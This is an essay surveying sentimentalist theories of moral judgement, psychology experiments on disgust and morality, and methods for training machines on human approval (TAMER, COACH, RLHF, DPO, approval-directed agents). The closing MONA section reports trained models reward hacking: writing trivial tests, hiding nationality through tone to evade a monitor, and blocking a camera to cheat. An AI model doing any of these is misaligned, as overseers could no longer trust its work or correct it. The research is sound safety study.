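If J. says that the neighbour's conduct was shameful, he means that the neighbour ought to be ashamed, which none of these theories quite captures. He need not mean that anyone actually feels ashamed or angry, since the neighbour may feel no shame and J. may have calmed down. In the 1980s John McDowell and David Wiggins developed this idea into the theory that a moral judgement is a belief that something merits a certain response. They compared values with colours, but McDowell noted that an object counts as red because it causes a certain experience in normal people, whereas a valuable object is "such as to merit" the response.

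This theory handles the earlier cases well. Ann believes that eating people merits blame and Beth believes that it does not, so they contradict each other. If everyone came to approve of slavery, it would still merit blame, as long as their approval had not changed what it deserves. And since "lying merits blame" states a belief, it keeps the same meaning in a conditional.

The obvious objection is that the theory is circular. Saying that conduct merits blame already evaluates it, so the theory explains little about what evaluation is. Wiggins added that we cannot identify the response without referring to the property. The natural way to distinguish blame from mere dislike is to say that blame is a response to something as wrong, but then "wrong" means meriting a response to something as wrong.

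McDowell and Wiggins did not deny this. McDowell called feelings and values "siblings", meaning that neither comes first. A circular account can still be informative. For example, we learn something from being told that being red has to do with looking red in a way that being square does not have to do with looking square. But we can check whether something looks red to normal people in daylight without using any standard of merit, and we have no similar way to check whether eating people merits blame. Beth can also accept the theory and go on eating people.

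Adam Smith had already proposed a way to avoid this circularity. He complained that the philosophers of his time who wrote about fitting feelings gave no measure of fitness, and he said that the only precise measure is the sympathetic feelings of the impartial and well-informed spectator. This makes the account informative again, but it also brings back the difficulties about ideal observers. Christine Tappolet instead holds that admiration for a man is correct in much the way that a belief is true, and that if either explains the other, the admiration is correct because he is admirable. On her view, emotions help people discover what is valuable but do not make it valuable.

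### The wrong kind of reason

Many philosophers explain merit in terms of reasons, holding that a person is admirable if and only if there is sufficient reason to admire him. Suppose an evil demon threatens to hurt you unless you admire it for making the threat. You seem to have an excellent reason to admire the demon, but it is not at all admirable. Bribes raise the same difficulty. If J.'s neighbour offered you 600 euros to admire him, you would have some reason to do so, but he would be no more admirable.

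Derek Parfit thought that threats and bribes are reasons to want to admire someone, or to try to come to admire him, but not reasons to admire him. This fits experience, since nobody can start admiring a man by thinking about the money on offer. We still need to know which considerations are reasons for admiration itself.

The American philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in 2000 that an emotion presents its object as having certain features, and is fitting if the object has them. Envy presents a rival as having something desirable that you lack. If a colleague gets the promotion you wanted, the value of the promotion is the right kind of reason for envy. The facts that envy is unkind, or that it will keep you awake, are the wrong kind of reason against it, because they don't affect whether your colleague has something worth having.

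A feeling can therefore be fitting even when it is wrong to have it. A racist joke may be funny, and so merit amusement, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. D'Arms and Jacobson call inferring that the joke isn't funny because one shouldn't laugh the "moralistic fallacy". Merit is therefore not the same as what a good person would feel. A good person might not envy a colleague or laugh at the joke, so we can't tell what is enviable or funny from how a good person reacts.

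This is convincing about jokes, but less clearly so about feelings that involve a person's values. D'Arms and Jacobson discuss Ben, who is ashamed of his parents because they were poor immigrants. A friend tells him not to be, because he cannot help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson regard this as the wrong kind of reason. Yao (2024), in *Priorities*, replies that the friend may mean that someone with the right values, whose self-respect depended only on what he was responsible for, would see the situation accurately and feel no shame. Whether or not the friend is right, she is talking about whether the shame is fitting. In earlier work, Yao also argued that philosophers whom D'Arms and Jacobson accuse of the moralistic fallacy need not be making the claims attributed to them.

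### Does wrongness merit a feeling of its own?

D'Arms and Jacobson developed their view in the book *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023). They explain what is funny, shameful, disgusting or fearsome by which emotions are fitting, and they try to avoid the circle that Wiggins accepted. If fear presented its object as fearsome, we could not use fear to explain what is fearsome. They therefore work out what an emotion is about largely from what it makes people do. Frightened people flee, freeze or shout, which are all ways of avoiding a threat, so fear is about threats. This also explains how a man can be afraid of flying when he knows that it is safer than driving. His fear moves him to avoid a threat whatever he believes, so he doesn't hold two contradictory beliefs.

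Behaviour does not always settle what an emotion is about. D'Arms and Jacobson hold that anger aims at retaliation and is a fitting response to an offence. Olson (2023), in a review also called *Rational Sentimentalism*, finds it perverse to suggest that parents angry with their children typically want to retaliate. Yao asks why anger should be about offences, rather than wrongdoing or merely being obstructed. She thinks nobody can choose between these without relying on some ethical view, which the appeal to psychology was meant to avoid.

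In the book, D'Arms and Jacobson reject the view that wrongness is whatever merits guilt or anger. Their example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in legend who sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia for the success of his fleet. Even if he did what he morally ought to have done, he still betrayed his daughter, so they think guilt would be fitting. They conclude that guilt can fit either a wrong or a personal betrayal, so meriting guilt is not the same as being wrong. In another of their cases, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. His guilt does not fit, though people admire him for feeling it.

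Olson replies for the moral sentimentalist that betraying one's daughter may always be wrong in one respect, even if it is right on the whole. Agamemnon's action then merits guilt in that respect but not on the whole, so guilt and wrongness match again. But this also means that a man who did exactly what he should have done has still done something wrong in a sense, and some people will find that no easier to accept than guilt without wrongdoing.

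The book's critics also question what makes any natural emotion fitting. D'Arms and Jacobson defend anger by arguing that people have a deep and wide concern with what others do and why. A concern is deep if people could get rid of it only with great sacrifice, if at all, and wide if it supports many of their other commitments. Olson replies that hostility to strangers may also be deep and wide, but that hardly makes it fitting. D'Arms and Jacobson accept that critical reflection can undermine some human tendencies, and Olson asks why it could not undermine the desire to retaliate. Yao objects that D'Arms and Jacobson move from what people naturally care about to what they have reason to care about. Yao also objects that an account limited to emotions found in all normal human beings does not cover whether gratitude, hope or grief is fitting.

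Na'aman (2024), in *The alchemists*, sees a tension in D'Arms and Jacobson's whole project, because they base certain values on facts about human feelings but also treat facts about those values as fundamental. Berker (2025), in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, challenges their claim that nobody can say when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without referring back to the emotion. Fear, for example, seems to fit whatever is likely to do serious harm. If that is correct, a bridge is dangerous because it may collapse, and fear fits it for that reason. A rationalist can say the same about blame. J.'s neighbour took a day's work from a man he barely knew and gave nothing for it. If that is enough to make his conduct wrong, blame fits it because it was wrong, not the other way round.

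## What do experiments show about emotion in moral judgement?

Psychologists can study the people who condemn J.'s neighbour, though no experiment can measure whether anger at him fits what he did. They can ask whether these people feel some emotion when they judge, whether the emotion changes their verdict, and whether they could reach a verdict without it. Each question needs its own evidence, because a reader might become angry only after deciding that the neighbour acted wrongly, in which case the anger would accompany his judgement without affecting it.

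### Emotions that accompany moral judgement

Few researchers doubt that emotion often accompanies moral judgement. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* says hardly anyone disputes that people sometimes feel disgust at a moral violation, though researchers may agree on little else. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) reviews some of the evidence. In one experiment, people who had just read about a moral violation were more likely to complete the letters REVOL_ING as "revolting" than as "revolving". In another, people who received an unfair offer of money made the face typical of disgust. But English speakers also say "disgusting" when they are angry, and someone may make that face on purpose to show disapproval.

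Brain scans also show activity in areas linked with emotion when people make moral judgements. But scans cannot show whether this activity causes the judgement or results from it, as Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. Surveys have the same limitation. People who are easily disgusted tend to judge others more harshly, but Landy and Goodwin suggest that people who judge harshly may pay more attention to things like dog mess that someone should have cleaned up, and so feel disgust more often.

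### Disgust by hypnosis

In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) used hypnosis to test whether changing a person's feelings, but not the facts, changes their moral judgement. They told 64 highly hypnotisable people that they would feel a pang of disgust when they read a certain word and would not remember being told. The word was "take" for half the groups and "often" for the others. The participants then read six stories about wrongdoing, three of which contained their word. In one, a congressman either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed". The participants rated how disgusting and how wrong each act was on a line that the experimenters converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

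Wheatley and Haidt analysed the answers of the 45 participants who had forgotten the instruction. Their wrongness ratings averaged 73.9 when the story contained their word and 64.7 when it did not. The hypnosis had evidently worked, because when assistants invited everyone to "take" a cookie, those with "take" as their word took about half as many as the others.

A second experiment, with 63 participants in the analysis, produced a smaller difference, 73.4 against 69.6, which was statistically significant on one of two tests. It also included a story with no wrongdoing, in which Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Participants rated the wrongness of his conduct at an average of 2.7 when the story lacked their word and 14.0 when it contained it. One participant who condemned him wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something."

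Sentimentalists treated the result for Dan's story as important evidence. Jesse Prinz wrote that people who read the trigger word in neutral stories tend to condemn the protagonist. May (2014), in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, replies that they did not, since a rating of 14 out of 100 is still close to "not at all morally wrong". He also points out a pattern that does not show in Wheatley and Haidt's averages. The word significantly changed the wrongness ratings for only two of the six stories in the first experiment, and for only Dan's among the seven in the second.

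Their participants also sometimes judged a more disgusting act less wrong. Without the trigger word, they gave a man who ate his dead dog 84 for disgust and 66 for wrongness, while they gave the corrupt congressman 39 for disgust and 79 for wrongness. A sentimentalist can plausibly explain this by saying that bribery makes people angry instead, but then disgust is at most one of several feelings involved.

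### How large is the effect?

Hypnosis works well only on some people, so other researchers tried ordinary ways of causing disgust. In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) ran four experiments, using a foul smell, a filthy workspace, the memory of something physically disgusting, and a film scene in which a drug addict searches a revolting public toilet. In each experiment, disgusted participants made harsher moral judgements than a control group. But in all except the one with the smell, the effect appeared only among people who pay close attention to their own bodies, such as those who notice at once when their mouths are dry.

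Landy and Goodwin combined the results of 50 experiments of this kind, published and unpublished, with about 5,000 participants. On average, disgust made moral judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19). If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, that would be about two points.

Even this may be too high. The average was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers and journals were more likely to publish positive results. When Landy and Goodwin used a standard statistical method to fill in the missing studies, the effect fell to −0.01. This method relies on guesses about unseen results, so it does not prove that the effect is zero.

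Landy and Goodwin also found that many of the experiments gave participants something to disapprove of. A person made to work at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and the annoyance could make him judge more harshly even if the disgust did not. Landy and Goodwin therefore regard 0.11 as an upper limit. The effect was larger for neutral acts like Dan's, at 0.21, but this figure came from only 13 experiments, and the unpublished ones again showed no significant effect.

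Disgusting tastes and smells had the strongest effects. One of the largest came from an experiment in which Prinz and two colleagues gave people a bitter drink. Ghelfi and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had repeated this experiment in eleven studies with 1,137 people in all and found no reliable effect.

It is also unclear whether disgust has a special effect on moral judgement. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. The ice water group judged most severely. In a second study, people touching the imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for offences against purity than for other offences, while those touching ice water did the opposite. The results suggest that physical discomfort, which is not a moral feeling,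 can also affect moral judgement.

These findings count against the claim that any passing disgust strongly affects moral judgement, but not against Hume, because the uneasiness that a bad smell causes is not what he meant by blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar answer on behalf of sentimentalists, whose main evidence, it says, is that people condemn the sorts of conduct that independently arouse anger or other negative feelings.

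But this answer also means that sentimentalists cannot use their best experiments as evidence. A researcher who wanted to make readers angrier with J.'s neighbour himself could add that he laughed about J. afterwards, but this would also give them a new reason to think badly of him. If they then judged him more harshly, she could not tell whether the anger or the new fact was responsible. Psychologists chose disgust from unrelated sources to avoid this problem.

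### Moral judgement after brain damage

If moral judgement requires emotion, people who lose some emotions should lose some moral judgements. Koenigs and colleagues tested six people who as adults had suffered damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Their intelligence was largely intact, but they showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt, and their skin did not respond normally to emotionally charged pictures. The researchers compared them with twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people.

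Everyone read 50 scenarios and said whether they would do what each proposed. Eleven were moral dilemmas that arouse relatively little emotion, such as whether to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The patients answered these much as the others did. Another 21 involved more upsetting acts, which Koenigs and colleagues divided further. In eight of these, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, virtually all the comparison participants said no. The patients also said no to all eight.

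The patients differed from the comparison participants on the remaining 13 dilemmas, where the comparison participants disagreed among themselves. In one, a person can save a number of people by smothering a baby. The odds that a patient would say yes were 4.7 times those for a healthy participant, so if half of the healthy participants said yes to a dilemma, about 82 per cent of the patients would. With only six patients, the estimate is very uncertain, but in all 13 dilemmas a larger proportion of patients than of either comparison group said yes.

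Koenigs and colleagues concluded that emotion is necessary for normal judgement in dilemmas of this kind. They suggested that the patients still knew the explicit rules to avoid harming people and to save as many as possible, but lacked the feeling that usually decides between them. This is a much narrower claim than saying that all moral judgement requires emotion, and the patients condemned abandoning a baby as firmly as anyone.

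These patients were not entirely without emotion either. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with this kind of damage reject unfair offers unusually often, apparently because they cannot control their anger. They were also injured as adults, after years of forming moral views with normal feeling. Prinz can therefore say that some emotion still influenced their judgements, or that they were repeating judgements they had first made with feeling.

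Kahane and Shackel (2008) objected to describing the patients as utilitarian, that is, as judging acts by the total welfare they produce. Koenigs and colleagues had sorted the dilemmas by how emotional they were and how people responded to them. Kahane and Shackel argued that researchers must sort the dilemmas by content to show that someone tends towards utilitarian judgement.

The wording of the question is another difficulty. Koenigs and colleagues asked, "Would you … in order to …?", which is about what a person would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students said both whether they would do the act and whether it was acceptable. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone to save others, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The brain-damaged patients may likewise have differed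 from other people more in what they were willing to do than in what they thought was right.

### Can psychopaths tell moral rules from conventions?

Psychopaths seem to offer a better test, because many have lacked guilt and empathy since childhood. Researchers often test them with a task designed for children. A child hears about someone talking in class or pulling another child's hair, and says whether it would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three accept that a teacher can permit talking but deny that she can make hair-pulling acceptable. They thus treat some acts as wrong even when an authority allows them.

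In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure psychiatric hospitals. The psychopaths did not draw the usual distinction, which Blair attributed to their lack of empathy. Someone unmoved by the pain of the child whose hair is pulled has no reason to see the act as worse than talking in class.

But they made the opposite mistake from the one this explanation predicts. They tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, even with permission, so they treated talking in class like pulling hair. Blair suggested that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, which may have seemed wise to people hoping for release. If he is right, the test measured their wish to make a good impression.

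In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues addressed this problem by giving 109 prisoners a version in which nobody could do well by calling everything morally wrong. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, but some components of psychopathy did. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports a similar pattern in offenders' answers to moral dilemmas, which were unrelated to total psychopathy scores but related in different ways to separate components. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues found only small associations between psychopathy and moral judgement.

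This is poor support for the claim that people without moral emotions cannot make moral judgements, but it doesn't refute the claim. Like Hare's amoralist, someone may know which acts other people consider morally wrong without thinking them wrong himself. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American online workers what they found acceptable and others what society would find acceptable. Its results suggest that psychopathic traits are connected with differences in both kinds of answer.

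No known condition removes every emotion while leaving a person able to answer questions, so nobody can test the claim in its strongest form. Hume does not need the strongest form, because his account of how people correct for distance allows some moral judgements without any present feeling.

### Judgements without reasons

Jonathan Haidt, who ran the hypnosis experiments with Wheatley, holds that most moral judgements come from quick, automatic feelings. He thinks people usually reason afterwards, like a lawyer, to defend a judgement they have already made. He supported this with people's responses to a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Many people condemned them, gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, and in the end said that it was just wrong. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding".

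The philosopher Daniel Jacobson thinks there is very little evidence that these people had no reasons. Peter Railton points out that sex between siblings carries a serious risk of emotional harm, even if this pair was lucky. People can condemn a drunk driver who hit nobody because he took a serious risk, and they can condemn the siblings for the same reason. Edward Royzman and colleagues tested this reply in 2015 and found that most participants did not believe the story's assurance that the act was harmless. If so, they had a reason that the interviewer had refused to accept.

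People can also respond to reasons they cannot put into words. A native speaker may hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to name the rule it breaks. In *Morality*, Barrett (2026) still cites dumbfounding in support of the view that some moral judgement involves no conscious reflection. That is a reasonable conclusion, but unconscious thought need not be emotional. May notes that Haidt himself had moved in this direction by 2008, when he was contrasting two kinds of cognition rather than reason and emotion, and that Haidt should probably no longer count as a sentimentalist.

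The hypnosis experiments give better evidence that people sometimes invent reasons, because the experimenters knew the real cause of the judgements. One participant who remembered the instruction admitted that they would "make up a reason to be disgusted". But Wheatley and Haidt did not report how many people did this, and May thinks it was probably a small minority.

### Feelings, rules and unconscious reasoning

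Prinz gives emotion the largest role. He thinks that judging something wrong consists in having a negative emotion towards it, and that a lasting moral value is a disposition to have such emotions. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong is disposed to be angry with thieves and to feel guilty if he steals. The disposition to feel guilt or shame distinguishes a moral value from distaste. A man who finds eating insects revolting is disgusted when he swallows one by accident, but he is not ashamed.

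Shaun Nichols argues that people learn rules about how to behave, and that feeling gives some of these rules a special seriousness. He found that people treat disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as spitting into one's glass at dinner, much as they treat moral wrongs. They said spitting would be wrong even if the host allowed it, but thought a host could permit other kinds of bad manners. Nichols's theory fits the brain-damaged patients better than Prinz's does, because the patients could have kept the rules after losing much of the feeling. It also explains why people do not morally condemn everything that upsets them, such as an earthquake, which causes great suffering but breaks no rule.

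In 2009, Royzman and other colleagues offered a different explanation of the dinner party. Landy and Goodwin report that, when people judged someone who spat into a napkin at the table, their belief that the act had a bad effect on somebody predicted their verdict better than their disgust did. In another experiment, participants had to choose between an act of incest and allowing serious harm. Their beliefs about which course would do less harm predicted their verdicts better than the relative strength of their disgust and sympathy. These experiments are valuable because the feelings were about the acts being judged and did not come from a smell or a drink. But they compare only how well beliefs and feelings predict judgements, and a person's feelings may influence his belief that someone is badly affected.

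May developed the rationalist explanation in a 2018 book, arguing that people usually reach moral judgements by reasoning from general principles about what matters morally, and that much of this reasoning is fast and unconscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he cites experiments in which people's verdicts depend on whether an agent meant to do harm and whether he used physical force on the victim. A reader who learns that J.'s neighbour had posted him a cheque that got lost will think better of the neighbour at once, without going through an argument.

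The encyclopedia answers that a sentimentalist can accept all this, since Hume also thought that much reasoning about the facts often comes before the feeling. It also says that people disapprove of the same sorts of things that make apes angry, and that a rationalist has to treat this as a coincidence. But if apes get angry when another animal hurts them or takes their food, a rationalist can say that they are reacting to harms that people have good reason to condemn. May's evidence shows that verdicts respond to morally relevant facts, but both sides expected that. To decide between them, researchers would have to show whether someone's feeling makes a further difference to his verdict once he has taken in every ordinary fact about a case. Researchers tried to do this in the experiments with induced disgust, but the disgust had nothing to do with the case, and they found a difference of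 a point or two, or none.

These disputes concern why people make the moral judgements they do and, for Prinz, what those judgements consist in. They do not affect the view that wrong conduct is conduct that merits blame, because conduct could merit blame whether or not anyone feels it. They bear only indirectly on whether feelings can justify a moral judgement. A large effect of induced disgust would have been a problem for sentimentalists on this last question, because if a foul smell could make people see an innocent student as a wrongdoer, they would have good reason to distrust their feelings about anyone.

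## How do machines learn from human approval?

Developers can train a machine on human approval without settling whether feeling or reasoning produced it, but they have to decide what an approval signal means. A click of praise might mean that the machine's last act was good, that it was better than usual, or that the machine should try to collect as many clicks as possible. The machine will behave differently depending on which reading they choose.

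### Praise and scolding

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, took praise to mean that the last act was good. Their method, TAMER, lets someone who cannot program train an agent, which here means a program that chooses actions. The trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. The agent then repeats these steps:

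1. It turns the trainer's latest signal into a number, positive for praise and negative for scolding.
2. It compares this number with the one it predicted for its last action and corrects its model of the trainer. If the trainer sent no signal, it corrects nothing, because he may have stopped paying attention.
3. It predicts how much approval each possible action would get and takes the one with the highest prediction.

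The agent never adds up future praise. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the agent need not work them out. Knox and Stone (2008) reported in *TAMER* that agents trained this way to play the computer game Tetris cleared an average of more than 50 lines by their third game. They learned about ten times as fast as the best programs that had no trainer. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) acknowledge that agents that pursue long-term approval demand less of the trainer when they succeed, but say that such agents are harder to design.

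Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but they had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green squares. The workers watched the dog make three trips, which the researchers had scripted, and rated every step from −50 to 50. On the first two trips, depending on the worker's group, the dog walked through the green squares, took an unnecessarily long detour around them or took the best route. On the third trip it always took the detour.

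All the workers saw the same first step on the third trip. Those whose dog had previously walked through the green squares gave this step an average of 9.8. Those whose dog had already taken the detour gave it an average of −18.3, and those whose dog had taken the best route gave it −10.8. Hume similarly observed that people make allowance for a usual degree of selfishness.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that praise measures an action's advantage, which is how much better it is than what the learner usually does. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour's advantage is 6 − 0 = 6 for a dog that usually walks through the green squares, but 6 − 10 = −4 for a dog that usually takes the best route. Once a dog always takes the detour, the detour's advantage is 0 and the trainer can stop praising the dog for it.

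Their algorithm, COACH, uses this idea. Praise makes the last action more likely, scolding makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. A TAMER agent, by contrast, can unlearn a behaviour when praise for it declines. But in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can fail to learn the best behaviour even when the trainer's signals do measure advantage. They proved that a modified version avoids this problem.

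The dog experiment only partly supports the theory. A third identical detour had an advantage of zero, so workers who had seen the first two should have been neutral about it. Instead, their average rating was the lowest of the three groups, though not significantly lower than that of workers whose dog had taken the best route. They may have compared the detour with the route they wanted to teach as well as with the dog's past behaviour.

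An agent that merely collects praise will misunderstand people who are trying to teach it. Suppose a trainer gives a dog 20 points for each step towards the goal and takes away only 5 for each step back. He means that forwards is right and backwards is wrong, but a dog that wanted points could keep stepping back and forth, gaining 15 each time. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two experiments whose results suggest that people expect a learner to treat rewards as comments on its actions rather than maximise them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues developed this finding in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). According to *Punishment*, people also expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does, provided it conveys a message.

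### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually asks raters only which of two outputs is better, so it does not matter that one person's 20 may be another person's 40. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues used about 900 comparisons of short video clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. By 2022, OpenAI was using the method to make language models follow instructions. It has four steps:

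1. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions.
2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Raters do this for thousands of questions.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, which gives every answer a score.
4. They train the language model to write answers that get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it answered at the start.

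The third step usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose 75 per cent of raters prefer A. The odds are three to one, so A's score must be ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than B's. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1.10 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 6.10 and 5. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' choices as likely as possible under it. A gap of 0 would predict an even split, and a gap of 2 would predict that 88 per cent prefer A. Both fit the data worse than a gap of 1.10.

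The formula assumes that a single scale lies behind people's choices. If 75 per cent prefer A to B and 75 per cent prefer B to C, each gap in score is ln 3, or about 1.10. The two gaps add up to ln 9, so 90 per cent should prefer A to C. But majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no set of scores can fit their choices. A gap of 1.10 between A and B can also mean either that everyone leans slightly towards A or that a quarter of the raters firmly prefer B.

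### Training the model on the scores

In the fourth step, developers train the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average score − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence measures how far the model has changed. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers need a penalty because the reward model has learned mainly from answers like those of the starting model and may give undeserved scores to answers that are very different.

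The best model by this measure multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model gives them equally often. With β at 1, the odds of A become three to one, so the model gives A 75 per cent of the time. With β at 0.5, the odds become nine to one, so the model gives A 90 per cent of the time. Raising that to 100 per cent would add 0.11 to the average score but 0.16 to the weighted penalty.

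| Penalty weight β | How often the model gives A, starting from 50% | How often the model gives A, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 16% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 99.98% |

With a light penalty, the model hardly ever gives B, although a quarter of the raters preferred it. With a heavy penalty, it behaves much as it did before this training. Its final behaviour therefore depends on its earlier behaviour and the size of the penalty the developers chose, as well as on what raters approved of.

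Many developers now use direct preference optimisation, a method researchers introduced in 2023, which applies the same formula in reverse and needs no separate reward model. If training with β at 0.5 raises A's probability from 50 to 90 per cent, the model behaves as though A's score were 0.5 × ln 9 = ln 3 higher than B's. Developers can therefore adjust the language model directly until these implied gaps fit the raters' choices.

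### Hugh rates and Arthur acts

In 2014, Christiano proposed an "approval-directed agent". He imagined a machine, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if he considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. TAMER works similarly, but it predicts a trainer's immediate signal rather than a considered rating.

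If Arthur's designers rewarded it for winning at chess, it would learn winning moves, whether or not Hugh could see why they were good. An approval-directed Arthur instead plays the moves Hugh would think good, so it may miss a brilliant move, but it also has no reason to adopt a harmful plan that Hugh would reject.

Hugh needs to know much less to rate an act than to judge an outcome, which might be the whole future of the world. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives the example of a machine choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the machine's evidence, not where it actually is. Roderick Firth's ideal observer had to know every non-moral fact because Firth wanted to say what makes an act right, whereas Christiano only wanted good enough guidance for a machine.

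Hugh still has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best option and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 to driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating of driving across falls to about −9 and Arthur takes the detour.

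Christiano expected such an agent to accept correction. If Hugh wants Arthur to switch itself off, he will rate that act highly, and Arthur will do it even if it calculates that it could help more by staying on. Christiano also thought that design mistakes would usually have mild effects. If Hugh rated acts carelessly, Arthur would work carelessly, but it would not pursue a mistaken goal against Hugh's wishes.

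That is plausible if Hugh's errors are random, but not if he regularly overrates a certain kind of act, because Arthur will then choose acts of that kind. Arbital acknowledges a related danger. A machine that learns from people's actual ratings may learn to propose acts whose descriptions distort the judgement of anyone who reads them. The raters also have perhaps a week to reflect, with help from other machines, and nobody knows whether that is enough to understand a more capable machine's proposals.

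### Approving of each step in advance

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a training method that uses part of Christiano's idea. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a machine earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, especially when the hacking takes several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step can earn credit for later rewards, so a machine can learn to prepare a cheat in one step and benefit from it in another. MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", gives each step credit only for its own reward, but an overseer can base that reward partly on how useful the step looks for the rest of the task.

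In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The first model earned a reward when its program passed its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned a lower reward during training but wrote programs that did better on separate, more thorough tests. Both methods used the same ratings, but an easy test increases the reward only in the second step, and MONA does not use that reward to train the first step.

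In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from the rewritten text. The researchers invented data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone instead. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, then based its decisions on that difference. After MONA training, changing an applicant's nationality did not affect the decision.

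The researchers think the model was already disposed not to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it.

MONA works only if approval does not depend on the actual outcome. In a further test, the researchers rated each rewritten application by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result. The model again learned to hide the nationality, because this led the copy to the "correct" decision. The overseer therefore has to rate a step by whether it seems likely to help, much as Hume's spectator judges a generous man in a dungeon by what generosity usually does.

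MONA also cannot prevent a cheat that takes a single step. A model can write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers, or it can please a user with one flattering reply. The method gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A machine trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues recommended the method for future systems whose plans people cannot follow, not for the systems of 2025.

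They had also tested MONA in a simple grid world, where an agent could cheat by blocking a camera and then pushing two boxes into a hole instead of the one its designers wanted. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from their released data that agents cheated 91.5 per cent of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA. That test used an overseer with perfect foresight. When Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples, his best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the perfect overseer. He trained his agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat, so his result does not show that learned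 approval is safe.

### Wanting approval without cheating for it

Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, defends Christiano's basic idea but rejects the training methods Christiano later developed for it. He begins with the problem that a machine trying to get a high rating from a person may deceive or brainwash them. The machine would not do this if it judged its plans by what the person thinks now, because a person who has not been brainwashed disapproves of a plan to brainwash them.

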